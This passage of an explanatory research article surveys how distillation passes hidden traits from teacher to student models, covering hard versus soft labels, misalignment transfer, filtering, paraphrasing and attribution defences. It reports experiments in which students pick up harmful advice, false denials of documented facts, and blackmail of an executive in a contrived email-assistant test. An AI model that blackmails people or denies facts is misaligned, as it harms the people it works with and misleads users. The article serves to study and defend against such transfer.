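Another experiment compared teachers that loved something with teachers that hated it. Students of cat-loving teachers named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, and students of cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. Those students seem to have picked up cats as a topic but not the teacher's attitude towards them. The teacher's attitude towards the colour crimson did pass to students, who named it as their favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and in 3% if their teacher hated it.

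## Full probabilities compared with sampled text

Students in the number-list experiments acquired the teacher's preferences even though they trained only on tokens it had sampled. Hiding a teacher's probabilities therefore doesn't stop traits from passing on, though it might weaken the transfer. For other properties, whether hard or soft labels pass on more depends on the property. Hard labels passed on more memorised text than soft labels did, but in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments they passed on no detectable trace of a refusal backdoor that students learned from probabilities.

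A single hard label carries very little information about a small probability. Suppose an ordinary teacher gives the number 87 a probability of 2% in some context, and a teacher with a hidden trait gives it 3%. One soft label shows the difference. With sampled labels, the only evidence is how often 87 turns up. Telling a probability $p$ from $p+\delta$ by two standard errors takes about

$$n = \frac{4\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

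draws. Here that is 784. If the trait raised the probability by only 0.1 percentage points, it would be about 78,000.

A training corpus easily contains that many draws, since 10,000 lists of ten numbers contain 100,000 draws. Most contexts occur only once, so the student can't estimate each distribution from repeated draws. But if the trait makes 87 slightly more likely in many contexts, training combines the evidence from all of them.

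The number-frequency experiment by Tang, Anand and Paulo is an extreme case of this, since Pythia-160M students kept much of the transfer when only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers remained. The frequencies were estimated from the first number in each of 10,000 answers, so the standard error on a frequency of 2% is only 0.14 percentage points. Shuffling the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits reduced transfer to near the control level in five of six comparisons, which shows that it mattered which numbers were common.

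### Noise in sampled labels

At temperature 1, the gradient for the student's logit $z_i$ is $q_i - p_i$ with a soft label. With a sampled token $y$, the target is 1 for that token and 0 for all others, and the gradient splits into two parts:

$$q_i - \mathbb{1}\{i=y\} = (q_i - p_i) + (p_i - \mathbb{1}\{i=y\})$$

The soft-label gradient is $q_i - p_i$, the student's probability for token $i$ minus the teacher's. The sampled gradient is this plus noise that averages to zero, because the teacher samples token $i$ with probability $p_i$. If the student gives the token 87 a probability of 2% and the teacher gives it 3%, the soft-label gradient is −0.01. The sampled gradient is 0.02 in 97% of cases and −0.98 in the other 3%, so its average is also −0.01.

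*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* measures the effect of this noise in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The teacher is the original model plus a known steering vector that makes it favour an animal. The student can learn only a single vector, so the cosine similarity between the two vectors measures how much of the trait it has recovered. Some students trained on the tokens in the teacher's number lists, and others on the teacher's full probabilities at the same positions.

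At the start of training, the two kinds of label gave almost the same gradient, and neither pointed clearly towards the teacher's vector. After many steps, students with soft labels had recovered the vector almost perfectly from a few hundred lists, while students with hard labels fell well short even with tens of thousands. A few hundred lists therefore contained enough information to identify the trait, and noise limited the hard-label students.

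The noise does most harm in directions that barely affect the number lists. Let $\lambda_i$ be how strongly a change along direction $i$ alters the next-token probabilities, $\delta_i$ the teacher's component in that direction, $\eta$ the learning rate and $N$ the number of training tokens. After $k$ steps, the student's expected squared error in that direction is about

$$(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2k}\,\delta_i^2 + \frac{\big(1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^k\big)^2}{N\lambda_i}$$

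The term with $\delta_i$ is the part of the trait that the student hasn't learned yet, and it shrinks with every step. The term with $N$ is noise that the student has fitted, and it grows towards $1/(N\lambda_i)$. Soft labels remove the noise term. With hard labels, a direction with a hundredth of the influence needs a hundred times as many tokens to reach the same precision.

Hard-label students should therefore have a best point to stop training, which comes later when they have more data. With 500 lists, the error was lowest after 100 steps. By step 1,000 it was nearly three times as high as for a student that had learned nothing. Each doubling of the data moved the best stopping point later, to 190, 330, 560 and then 880 steps. Repeating a small set of number lists can't average out the noise fixed in it, which also helps explain why new lists increase transfer more than repetition does.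 Sampling more answers to the same 500 prompts worked as well as adding new prompts.

This setting is simpler than ordinary distillation because the trait is a single vector and the student can learn only a single vector. The paper leaves open whether noise explains the data requirement when a student trains with LoRA or changes all its weights.

### Estimating probabilities from hard labels

An outsider can often approximate a soft label from a teacher that returns only hard ones. If the teacher is a language model that samples at temperature 1, the outsider can do this by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting the answers. A classifier that always returns its top class gives the same answer each time, but the outsider can alter the input instead.

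Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, did this for image classifiers. To estimate how close a photo of a cat is to "fox", the method moves the photo in a straight line towards a photo of a fox until the teacher's answer changes. It then slides along the boundary between the two answers to find the nearest point. If $r_n$ is the distance to the boundary with class $n$ and $S$ is the sum of $1/r_n$ over all the wrong classes, the estimated logits are

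$$z_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad z_n = \frac{1}{r_n S^2}$$

With "fox" at distance 1 and "truck" at distance 3, the logits are 0.75 for "cat", 0.56 for "fox" and 0.19 for "truck". Wang reports that students trained on such labels were competitive with those trained by methods that need more access to the teacher. The labels reflect distances between images, so they may not match the teacher's real probabilities. The experiments also tested model compression, not hidden traits. Still, the results show that a teacher's top answers contain a good deal of information about how it ranks the others.

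### Misalignment through three channels

Askin and colleagues compared SFT, off-policy distillation and on-policy distillation using a trait that matters for safety. They wrote harmful and harmless answers for 12 combinations of subject (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Fine-tuning an aligned chat model on 4,100 harmful answers from one combination produced a misaligned teacher. The student started from the same aligned model and trained on 240 harmless prompts about 29 topics, with up to five responses to each.

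Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, removed doubtful teacher responses before training. It later judged the students' answers and counted those that were coherent but badly misaligned. All three channels used the same prompts and number of training steps, but each used its own best learning rate.

The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. The first two columns of figures average over four Llama-3.1-8B teachers, misaligned on medical or sports advice or critique. Before any of this training, 6.7% of the Llama model's answers were misaligned. The remaining columns use general prompts and average over all 12 teachers and all 12 kinds of test question. Their figures are lower partly because summarising leaves less room for harm.

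| Model | Llama, general prompts | Llama, mathematics | Llama, all 12 | OLMo-3-7B, all 12 | Qwen3-14B, all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 83.3 | 83.3 | 52.1 | 46.5 | 49.8 |
| SFT student | 57.6 | 25.6 | 29.8 | 26.3 | 27.1 |
| On-policy student | 67.2 | 24.5 | 41.2 | 36.5 | 38.9 |
| Off-policy student | 71.5 | 31.8 | 39.9 | 36.0 | 39.7 |

SFT and off-policy distillation used the same teacher-written text, so the labels alone account for the difference between them. In the first column, SFT students acquired about 66% of the teacher's rise above the original 6.7%, and off-policy students about 85%, so hard labels transmitted less of the misalignment but still most of it. SFT students stopped getting worse by the second pass through the data, as we would expect if the noise in a fixed sample limits them. Askin and colleagues didn't vary the number of responses per prompt, so it is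 unclear whether a larger sample would close the gap.

The on-policy result is more surprising because the student never trained on the teacher's text and received only one number per token, yet it became about as misaligned as the off-policy student. Askin and colleagues suggest that the teacher's guidance is effective because it applies to text the student is already likely to write. On-policy labels may also be less noisy. If teacher and student give the sampled token the same probability, the difference in their log-probabilities is zero, so the token has no effect. In SFT, a sampled token changes even a student that already matches its teacher.

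In on-policy distillation, the teacher's scores on acceptable text were enough to make the student misaligned. To test whether the effect depended on reinforcing misaligned answers that the student occasionally wrote, the researchers had Gemini remove doubtful responses from the student's text before each update, leaving 80% to 85% of all responses. After three passes, average misalignment was 39.6% with this filter and 39.3% without it in Llama, 37.6% and 36.8% in Qwen, and 33.8% and 34.4% in OLMo.

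### Changing the text but not the teacher

Prompts made a large difference. In the mathematics column, the students trained on 7,500 competition problems, with over six times as many responses and about twice as many training steps as in the general-prompt runs, but acquired only 23% to 33% of the teacher's rise. Askin and colleagues suggest that mathematical answers contain fewer places where a misaligned teacher would write something different. This agrees with Cloud and colleagues' theorem, in which how far a student moves towards its teacher depends on how much the teacher's change affects the teacher's outputs on the training data.

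The researchers also varied who wrote the answers. Off-policy distillation on the teacher's solutions to a random 2,000 of the problems produced 28.0% misaligned answers, slightly below the 31.8% with all 7,500. Using the dataset's own reference solutions to the same 2,000 problems produced 21.8%. The teacher didn't write the reference solutions, so the misalignment must have come from the probabilities it gave to tokens in them. On general prompts, the source of the text mattered even less. Students of a Llama teacher gave 60.4% misaligned answers when the text came from a Llama model, 58.0% when it came from Qwen and 57.5% when it came from OLMo.

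Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines the direction of transfer and the data determine the amount. They tested the direction by pairing a teacher misaligned on one combination of subject and task with text from a model misaligned on another. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen3-14B students on four kinds of question.

| Teacher misaligned on | Text from model misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
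|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 25.8 | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5 | 26.5 | 76.0 | 42.8 |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 5.8 |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5 | 24.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 |

Changing the text moved each figure by at most five points, while changing the teacher moved most of them by 30 or more. The teacher clearly determined where the student became misaligned. It also strongly affected how misaligned the student became, so direction and amount are less separate than the conclusion suggests.

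Distillation from an aligned teacher corrected misaligned students even when the training text was harmful. The researchers took 800 of the harmful answers that had made a Llama student misaligned when used as hard labels. They then used these answers as context for an aligned teacher's soft labels in off-policy distillation. Misalignment fell from 75.3% to 3.3%, and the same method reduced it from 70.1% to 0.4% in a Qwen student. When a student learns from full probabilities, the training text is therefore a poor guide to what it will learn.

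All of these students had the same starting weights as their teachers, and the general prompts covered the same four tasks as the test questions. Both choices probably made transfer easier than in many real uses of distillation.

### Teachers and students with different starting weights

Tang, Anand and Paulo tested whether a teacher and student need to share starting weights, using small language models without chat training. In the hard-label tests, they fine-tuned teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal, and trained each student on 10,000 number lists from its teacher. They measured the probability each student gave that animal. Control students trained on lists from the original model.

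The researchers tried many training settings and counted how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student for the same pair of models. Chance would rarely produce a share above 6%. The next table shows these shares and, for the students that exceeded the controls, the rise in the animal's probability in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median rise | Largest rise |
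|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia-160M model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia, 160M and 410M parameters | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Same OLMo-1B model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
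| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Hard labels can therefore pass on a preference between models that share neither weights, data nor architecture, but the effect is usually small. The typical effect is smaller than the medians, which leave out every student that failed to beat the controls. The largest rises between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

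The researchers had to retrain some of the models for this comparison. In the released checkpoints for a published set of Pythia models, the weights after one training step were identical to the original model's, although the models were supposed to have different initial weights.

### Faster transfer through soft labels

For the soft-label tests, the researchers fine-tuned teachers to prefer bears or another animal, using about 8,000 invented documents that mentioned in passing how much people love that animal. The student continued passages of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its full next-token distribution at every position. An automatic filter removed any continuation that named an animal. Control students learned from teachers fine-tuned on similar documents that didn't mention animals.

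With soft labels, every student in the Pythia-160M tests acquired the preference, and students that shared their teacher's weights had no consistent advantage. The preference also passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including Pythia models of various sizes, an OLMo model and two Qwen models. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student acquired a stronger preference than it did from a teacher built on its own base model.

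Soft labels also needed less data. After about 5,000 texts, the median rise in the animal's probability was 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the animal, compared with peaks of 16 to 43 points after 20,000 to 60,000 texts. A few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts gave. Reuse works because a soft label contains no sampling noise, so even a small set of texts gives the student the teacher's exact probabilities at each position in them.

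The hard-label and soft-label tests also differed in how the teachers learned their preferences and what text the students trained on. Some of the extra tests reduced these differences. A teacher fine-tuned on preference sentences, as in the hard-label tests, also passed on its preference through soft labels. Students also picked up their teachers' preferences when they trained on existing text instead of their own, with either direction of KL divergence.

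Transfer between two models can be much stronger in one direction than the other. Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. The ability to pass on a preference also developed earlier in pretraining than the ability to acquire one. Soft-label teachers built from the step-2,000 checkpoint could influence students from later checkpoints, but later teachers had almost no effect on a student from step 2,000. A developer who tests a teacher by distilling it into the teacher's own base model could therefore miss a trait that a different student would acquire.

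The strength of a teacher's preference also did not fully predict how much of it the student picked up. Teachers fine-tuned on documents that mentioned bears near the beginning gave "bear" about the same probability as teachers whose documents mentioned them near the end, but they passed on much less of the preference.

Most of the detailed experiments used Pythia-160M, which is tiny by current standards, and the only traits tested were preferences for animals, trees and colours. Larger chat models may behave differently, and a tendency to give harmful advice is much less tied to particular words than a preference for bears is.

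### Top-ranked tokens and animal names

Soft labels can reveal the teacher's preference for bears quite directly, because they include the probability of the word "bear" at every position, even in text about something else. This probably explains why shared weights mattered so little with soft labels. A list of numbers doesn't include these probabilities, so the student has to acquire the preference through side effects that depend more on its own weights.

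Tang, Anand and Paulo computed the forward KL loss over only the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens. In Pythia-160M, transfer of the hidden signal was strongest when $K$ was between 5 and 30, and weaker with the full vocabulary. The fine-tuned teacher ranked words related to bears among its ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as the original model did, so the truncated loss often included them.

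The form of the loss may also have strengthened the signal. The researchers show that the truncated loss is lowest when the student gives each retained token $i$ the probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S_K} p_j}$$

where $S_K$ is the set of retained tokens, and gives every other token zero. If the teacher gives "bear" 2% and its top ten tokens hold 60% in total, the student's target for "bear" is 3.3%. This distortion has a cost. In transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, the student's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 1.7 times that of the untrained student with the full vocabulary and 3.1 times with only the top token.

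NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning should avoid this distortion because it keeps the 128 highest logits and a slot for the remaining probability. It would still retain any trait-related word whose logit is among those 128.

To test how much of the transfer depended on the animal's name, the researchers removed 43 tokens for ten animals from both models' logits before computing the loss. With $K$ at 10, transfer fell sharply. Some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same Pythia-160M model, but almost none when Pythia-160M taught Pythia-410M. This fits the idea that a student with its teacher's weights can also learn from tokens unrelated to the animal, while a different student relies mainly on explicitly related ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some spellings of "bear" and possibly other related words stayed in the loss. The same test would be hard to run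 on Askin and colleagues' teachers because misalignment has no comparable short list of words.

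## Filtering, rewriting and replacing the teacher's answers

A developer who trains a student on a teacher's written answers can read and change those answers first. If the teacher has an unwanted trait, the developer can delete every answer that shows it, reword the answers, or replace them with a different teacher's answers to the same prompts. In tests on Gemini and several open models, deletion did very little to reduce the trait, but replacing a small share of the answers removed much or all of it in some cases.

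### Separating the prompts from the answers

In June 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind looked for the origin of three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after supervised fine-tuning. The first was date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026. The team gave it 800 prompts to summarise documents from that year and counted how often it expressed doubt. To test the second trait, negative emotion, the team repeatedly told the model that it was wrong and had another model rate the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. The third was blackmail, which the team tested in a highly contrived scenario. In such scenarios, the model works as a company's email assistant and discovers an executive's affair, which it could use as leverage.

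Traits like these could come from pretraining, from the choice of fine-tuning prompts, or from the answers to those prompts. To find out which, the team took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an openly documented model that does not show the traits after its own fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts several times, changing only the source of the answers. One set was Olmo's original training answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. The other sets came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

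The student showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not when trained on Olmo's. The prompts and the pretrained model were the same in both cases, so the answers must have caused the difference. Kimi's and GLM's answers gave much the same result as Olmo's. Students generally scored higher on these two traits if their teachers did, but they were less confused about dates than their teachers and blackmailed more often.

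By contrast, changing only the teacher would not have fixed negative emotion. It fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher then made little difference. Pretraining also seemed to matter, because Gemini's pretrained model showed more negative emotion than Olmo's after both had trained on Olmo's data.

Olmo's lack of blackmail is weak evidence of good behaviour, because Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed it slightly less often than the other Gemini students. But it was the least likely to blackmail once it had noticed, so a loss of ability doesn't fully explain the improvement.

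### Dropping prompts and switching teachers

The team then mixed the two sets of answers. When they chose at random which prompts got Gemini's answer, date confusion rose roughly in proportion to Gemini's share of the answers. The blackmail results were noisier, and fewer Gemini answers seemed to be enough to produce blackmail.

Next they chose particular groups of prompts, guessing which might matter. For date confusion, the important group was the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it was the 540 prompts where either answer involved role-play. The results followed the same pattern in both cases:

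| Selected prompts (5–7% of the data) | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Present |
| Dropped | Olmo's answers | Absent |

Gemini's answers to these few prompts were enough to produce the trait. Replacing those answers removed it, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect.

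A simple model shows how all four results can be true at once. Suppose the student's behaviour $b$ in the blackmail test is a weighted average over its training answers:

$$b = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if Gemini wrote answer $i$ and 0 if it came from Olmo's data, $w_i$ is the answer's relevance to the test, and $b$ is the weighted average of the $b_i$. If each of the 540 role-play answers has a weight of 1 and each of the other 9,460 has a weight of 0.01, the two groups have total weights of 540 and 94.6. If Gemini wrote everything, $b$ is 1. Dropping the role-play answers leaves $b$ at 1, because Gemini wrote all the remaining answers. Replacing them with Olmo's answers lowers $b$ to 94.6 out of 634.6, or 0.15. If Gemini wrote only the role-play answers, $b$ is 0.85.

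This is only an illustration, because real students can also use what they learned in pretraining. It does show how deletion and replacement differ. Deletion removes the teacher's example and leaves the student to generalise from the teacher's other answers, while replacement also adds an example of different behaviour.

Only changes in the date prompts affected date confusion more than expected, but almost every group of prompts the team tried affected blackmail. One group consisted of 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, that Gemini or Olmo's teachers had refused. Using Gemini's answers for only these prompts increased blackmail, although they made up less than 1% of the data. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails in this test because it tends to play along with fictional scenarios, and that the student picks up this tendency. If so, a filter that looks for blackmail or threats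 would miss the answers that teach the student this tendency.

### The same effect in open models

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) cites experiments by Arthur Conmy in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from teacher to student even after filtering. Teacher and student were open models from different families. Conmy used 20,000 prompts with the same mix of subjects as Olmo's fine-tuning data.

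In the blackmail test, the teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed nearly every time. The student, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, blackmailed in 4.7% of trials before distillation and 25.8% afterwards, averaged over three training runs. When Conmy deleted the 844 prompts that involved role-play, the student's rate barely changed, at 26.2%. When he kept those prompts but replaced the teacher's answers with Qwen3.5-9B's, the rate fell to 8.7%. This was still above Qwen's own rate of 2% and the student's original 4.7%, so replacing 4% of the answers removed most of the increase but perhaps not all of it.

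The censorship test measured how often a model denied documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the treatment of the Uyghurs. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of them. The student, a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters, denied about 1% before training. Conmy filtered the training data for anything sensitive about China, but the filter flagged only four of the 20,000 answers. After training on the rest, the student denied about 35% of the facts.

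There was almost nothing to delete or replace here, so Conmy added 660 new prompts about China. Training on Qwen's answers to them raised the student's rate of false denials to 48%, while training on more honest answers from Gemma 3 27B lowered it to about 5%. The test questions were not among the 660 prompts but covered the same subject, so the student may have learned to be honest only about China. If Qwen's answers had also made the student less honest about something else, Gemma's answers might not have corrected that.

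Negative emotion passed from Gemma 3 27B to a pretrained Qwen model, mostly in a mild form. Conmy deleted the 1,011 of 20,000 answers that scored at least 1 out of 10 for negative emotion, and the student trained on the rest had an average score of 0.68. A stricter filter, which combined the judgements of several raters, removed 1,988 answers but lowered the average only to 0.63. Both averages were well above that of a student trained on Llama's answers. Conmy did not test replacement for this trait.

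### Students that did not acquire the trait

Gemma's blackmail did not pass to every student. After the same training, Qwen3.5-9B-Base blackmailed in at most 1% of trials and the small Llama model in about 3%. We can learn little from the Llama result because nearly half of that student's responses were gibberish or otherwise broken. The Qwen result is more interesting because that student did engage with the scenario, though in one recorded case it dismissed the emails about the affair as personal and ignored them. Nemotron, unlike Qwen, had already received chat training, but Conmy found no good evidence that this explained the difference.

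Conmy also looked for date confusion in eight Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models and found none. The same test found none in Gemini 3 Flash, where Google DeepMind had seen date confusion, so the test may have been too weak to detect it.

Censorship also failed to transfer in a commercial setting. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American models on financial answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on sensitive questions about China than on matched questions, but its students were no more censored than the original American model. The researchers' company promotes models trained this way, so it has an interest in this result. The result is still plausible, because financial problems give a censored model few chances to answer differently from an uncensored one, whereas the Olmo prompts cover a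 wide range of subjects. Askin and colleagues similarly found that misalignment passed less readily through mathematics than through general prompts.

The two censorship experiments also used different students. Conmy's student had no chat training, so it had to learn how an assistant should answer political questions from Qwen's answers alone. The American model had learned this before it saw any of DeepSeek's answers. Training the same student on both kinds of prompt would show whether the prompts' subject or the choice of student caused the different results.

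### Why filters miss the trait

The most ordinary explanation is that some answers show the trait too mildly for a filter to detect, and the student generalises from them to stronger forms. Conmy's stricter filter is some evidence against this. It removed 977 more answers, 93% of which received no score above 2 out of 10 from any rater, so it caught many mild cases, but the student hardly improved. Even milder cases may have remained. In the censorship test, for example, Qwen might defer to official positions when answering political questions about other countries, which a filter for Chinese subjects would not flag.

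Another possibility is that the student infers what kind of assistant would write such answers and then behaves as that assistant would in other situations. This would explain why many different subsets of Gemini's answers increased blackmail. The simplest version of this idea fits the evidence poorly. If the student recognised the answers as Gemini's and adopted everything it associates with Gemini, Gemini's three traits should not have responded differently to the same changes. Conmy tested a similar idea by deleting all answers that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but expressed just as much negative emotion.

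Fine-tuning data can also leave a behaviour underspecified. If none of the prompts involve repeated criticism, the student's reaction to criticism may come mainly from pretraining. This might explain Gemini's negative emotion, though Google DeepMind's team is unsure whether the original prompts left the behaviour unspecified or came with answers that taught it. Underspecification alone can't explain Gemini's blackmail or date confusion, because these changed when the teacher did, while the prompts and pretrained model stayed the same. But it helps explain why deletion fails, since deleting all the role-play leaves the student with no direct examples of how to behave during role-play.

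Subliminal learning seems less likely to be the main cause. Google DeepMind's teacher and student started from different weights, and so did Conmy's. Number lists can pass preferences between different base models, but the effect is usually small. A signal spread evenly through unrelated text also wouldn't explain why 540 role-play answers were enough to produce blackmail. The training text was ordinary prose, which can convey a lot about a teacher's attitudes without any hidden signal.

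The evidence best fits an account in which the student learns a broad tendency, such as readiness to play along with a story, from many harmless answers and applies it wherever the remaining data give no better guidance. This account combines the first two explanations, which the experiments so far can't separate. It would also explain why filtering the student's own text made so little difference in Askin and colleagues' on-policy runs, where the misaligned teacher still scored the remaining text.

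Filtering might itself create a signal, because the pattern of missing prompts could give the student information about the teacher even if every remaining example is harmless. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) compared an unsafe teacher with harmless control teachers on the same 60 prompts. In three cases, the filter removed 39% to 84% of the unsafe teacher's outputs but almost none of the controls'. This left the unsafe teacher's student with examples for only 22 to 52 of the prompts.

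The evidence for this is tentative. In eight of ten comparisons, students tended to show more of the trait when the filter had kept less of the data, but that pattern could easily be due to chance. It could also arise because the most strongly affected teachers would both lose more answers to the filter and have more of the trait to pass on. Transfer still occurred with larger models, where the filter removed little, so heavy filtering isn't necessary for it. More generally, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, warn that auditing or filtering parts of a dataset separately can miss effects that depend on the whole mixture.

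### Paraphrasing the answers

Rewording the teacher's answers should help if the trait passes through their phrasing. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether phrasing alone can pass on a trait. They prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects, several times each. They kept only paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness and that contained no words related to the animal.

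The researchers fine-tuned the original model on 10,000 of these paraphrases and compared it with a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the animal prompt. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the biased teacher's student chose the animal. The last column is for paraphrases of sentences that criticised the animal, for instance by calling dolphins vicious bullies.

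| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Critical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 | – |
| Elephant | 2.6 | – |
| Wolf | 2.1 | – |

The figure for owls could be due to chance. The dolphin and eagle results are clearer, and the student's preference grew by about the same amount whether the text criticised the animal or didn't mention it. The criticism can't have raised the preference simply by mentioning the animal, because critical paraphrases from the unbiased teacher had no clear effect.

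A developer therefore can't rely on checking that the content of a teacher's text is right. But the biased teacher did all the paraphrasing here, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a clean model reworded the answers. That defence would be more realistic and might remove this kind of signal.

Paraphrasing would probably do less to change a teacher's choice of content. Suppose someone asks for three reasons to visit a city, and a teacher that favours religion names its cathedral first. A faithful paraphrase will still put the cathedral first, whereas a different teacher might not mention it. The Phantom Transfer dataset, which Rosser and colleagues used, tests this kind of bias with teachers that answer ordinary instructions while favouring a person, religion or country. Paraphrasing every answer did not stop the bias from passing to the student, according to Barlark's *Researchers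 Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written news article.

Other defences change how the student trains on the teacher's text. Amjith and colleagues cite work in which most subliminal transfer from number lists disappeared after masking the divergence tokens, which are the tokens where teachers with different traits would write different things. Inoculation prompting adds the prompt that produced the trait to the student's training examples. The student can then associate the trait with that prompt and may not show it when the prompt is absent. Both methods require the developer to know which trait to look for.

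A developer who does know which trait to look for could instead test the teacher for it. Gisler and colleagues recommend recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model directly. If it has the trait, the developer could choose another teacher or try to suppress the trait before generating any data, as the unlearning experiments did with dangerous capabilities.

### Finding the responsible answers

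Replacing every answer would mean losing whatever made the original teacher worth imitating. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour, so it might allow a developer to replace only a few answers.

In the simplest version, let $m$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the student's probability of praising a politician, and let $\ell_i$ be the training loss on answer $i$. One step of gradient descent on that answer, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the behaviour by about

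$$a_i = -\eta\,\nabla m^\top \nabla \ell_i$$

To first order, deleting an answer whose effect is $a_i$ changes the behaviour by $-a_i$, and replacing it with a clean answer whose effect is $a_i'$ changes it by $a_i' - a_i$. If the original answer raises the measure by 0.3 and the clean one lowers it by 0.2, deletion reduces the measure by 0.3 and replacement reduces it by 0.5. Because the result also depends on the clean answer, the answers most worth replacing are not always the ones with the worst effects.

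Rosser and colleagues tested attribution on matched answers from biased and clean teachers. In the version that Barlark describes, Gemma 3 12B served as both teacher and student, and each biased teacher favoured Ronald Reagan, Stalin, Catholicism or the United Kingdom. Students trained on the unchanged data mentioned their teacher's favoured subject in 63% of responses. The table shows the rate after replacing 1% of the biased answers, chosen in different ways.

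| How the 1% was chosen | Responses that mention the subject |
|---|---|
| At random | 61% |
| By a language model reading the answers | 54% |
| By MAGIC, an existing attribution method | 37% |
| By SwapMagic, the researchers' new method | 31% |

These figures come from Barlark's article rather than directly from the researchers, so they are less certain. If they are right, a small share of the answers has a large effect, but a language model can't easily identify those answers by reading them. Replacing answers generally worked better than deleting them, as in the Gemini experiments. Some of that advantage came from adding clean data, since random replacement helped too.

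The researchers reportedly consider this dataset unusually favourable to their methods, because it is easy to estimate how changing the data will affect training. The methods were slow and expensive, and early attempts in more realistic settings failed. Nobody has yet shown that attribution can find the answers responsible for a trait like Gemini's blackmail.

### Detecting a trait nobody has named

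Attribution needs a measure of the behaviour, so it can't help a developer who doesn't know what the teacher might be passing on. SALVE, a method from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searches the training data for an unknown trait by trying to reconstruct the teacher's system prompt. Suppose the teacher wrote responses $y$ to prompts $x$ under a hidden system prompt $s^*$. If the original model uses some other system prompt $s$, its average loss on those responses is a cross-entropy. It equals the entropy of the teacher's responses, which doesn't depend on $s$, plus a KL divergence that is zero when $s$ equals $s^*$. The hidden prompt therefore predicts the data at least as well as any other prompt. Finding it means searching an enormous number of possible texts, which SALVE does in three steps:

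1. Train 128 vectors that take the place of the system prompt's tokens, leaving the model's weights unchanged.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, so that it puts the vectors into words.
3. Build up the wording one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

The researchers tried this on number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The reconstructed prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The best earlier method succeeded in 7 of 20, and seven others never did. The average loss was 0.523 with no system prompt, 0.437 with SALVE's prompts and 0.410 with the teachers' actual prompts.

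SALVE sometimes named the trait even when a student trained on the same data did not acquire it. A positive result therefore shows that the data contain a signal, but a student trained on them may still not acquire the trait. SALVE was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from steering vectors rather than prompts. A trait that came from a teacher's own fine-tuning might be even harder to describe in a short prompt.

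GradDiff, another method from Rosser and colleagues, also works without a description of the trait. According to Barlark, it linked the four biased datasets to US politics, Soviet history, devotional language and British spelling. These labels are vaguer than the teacher's preferences, but they would give a developer something to investigate.

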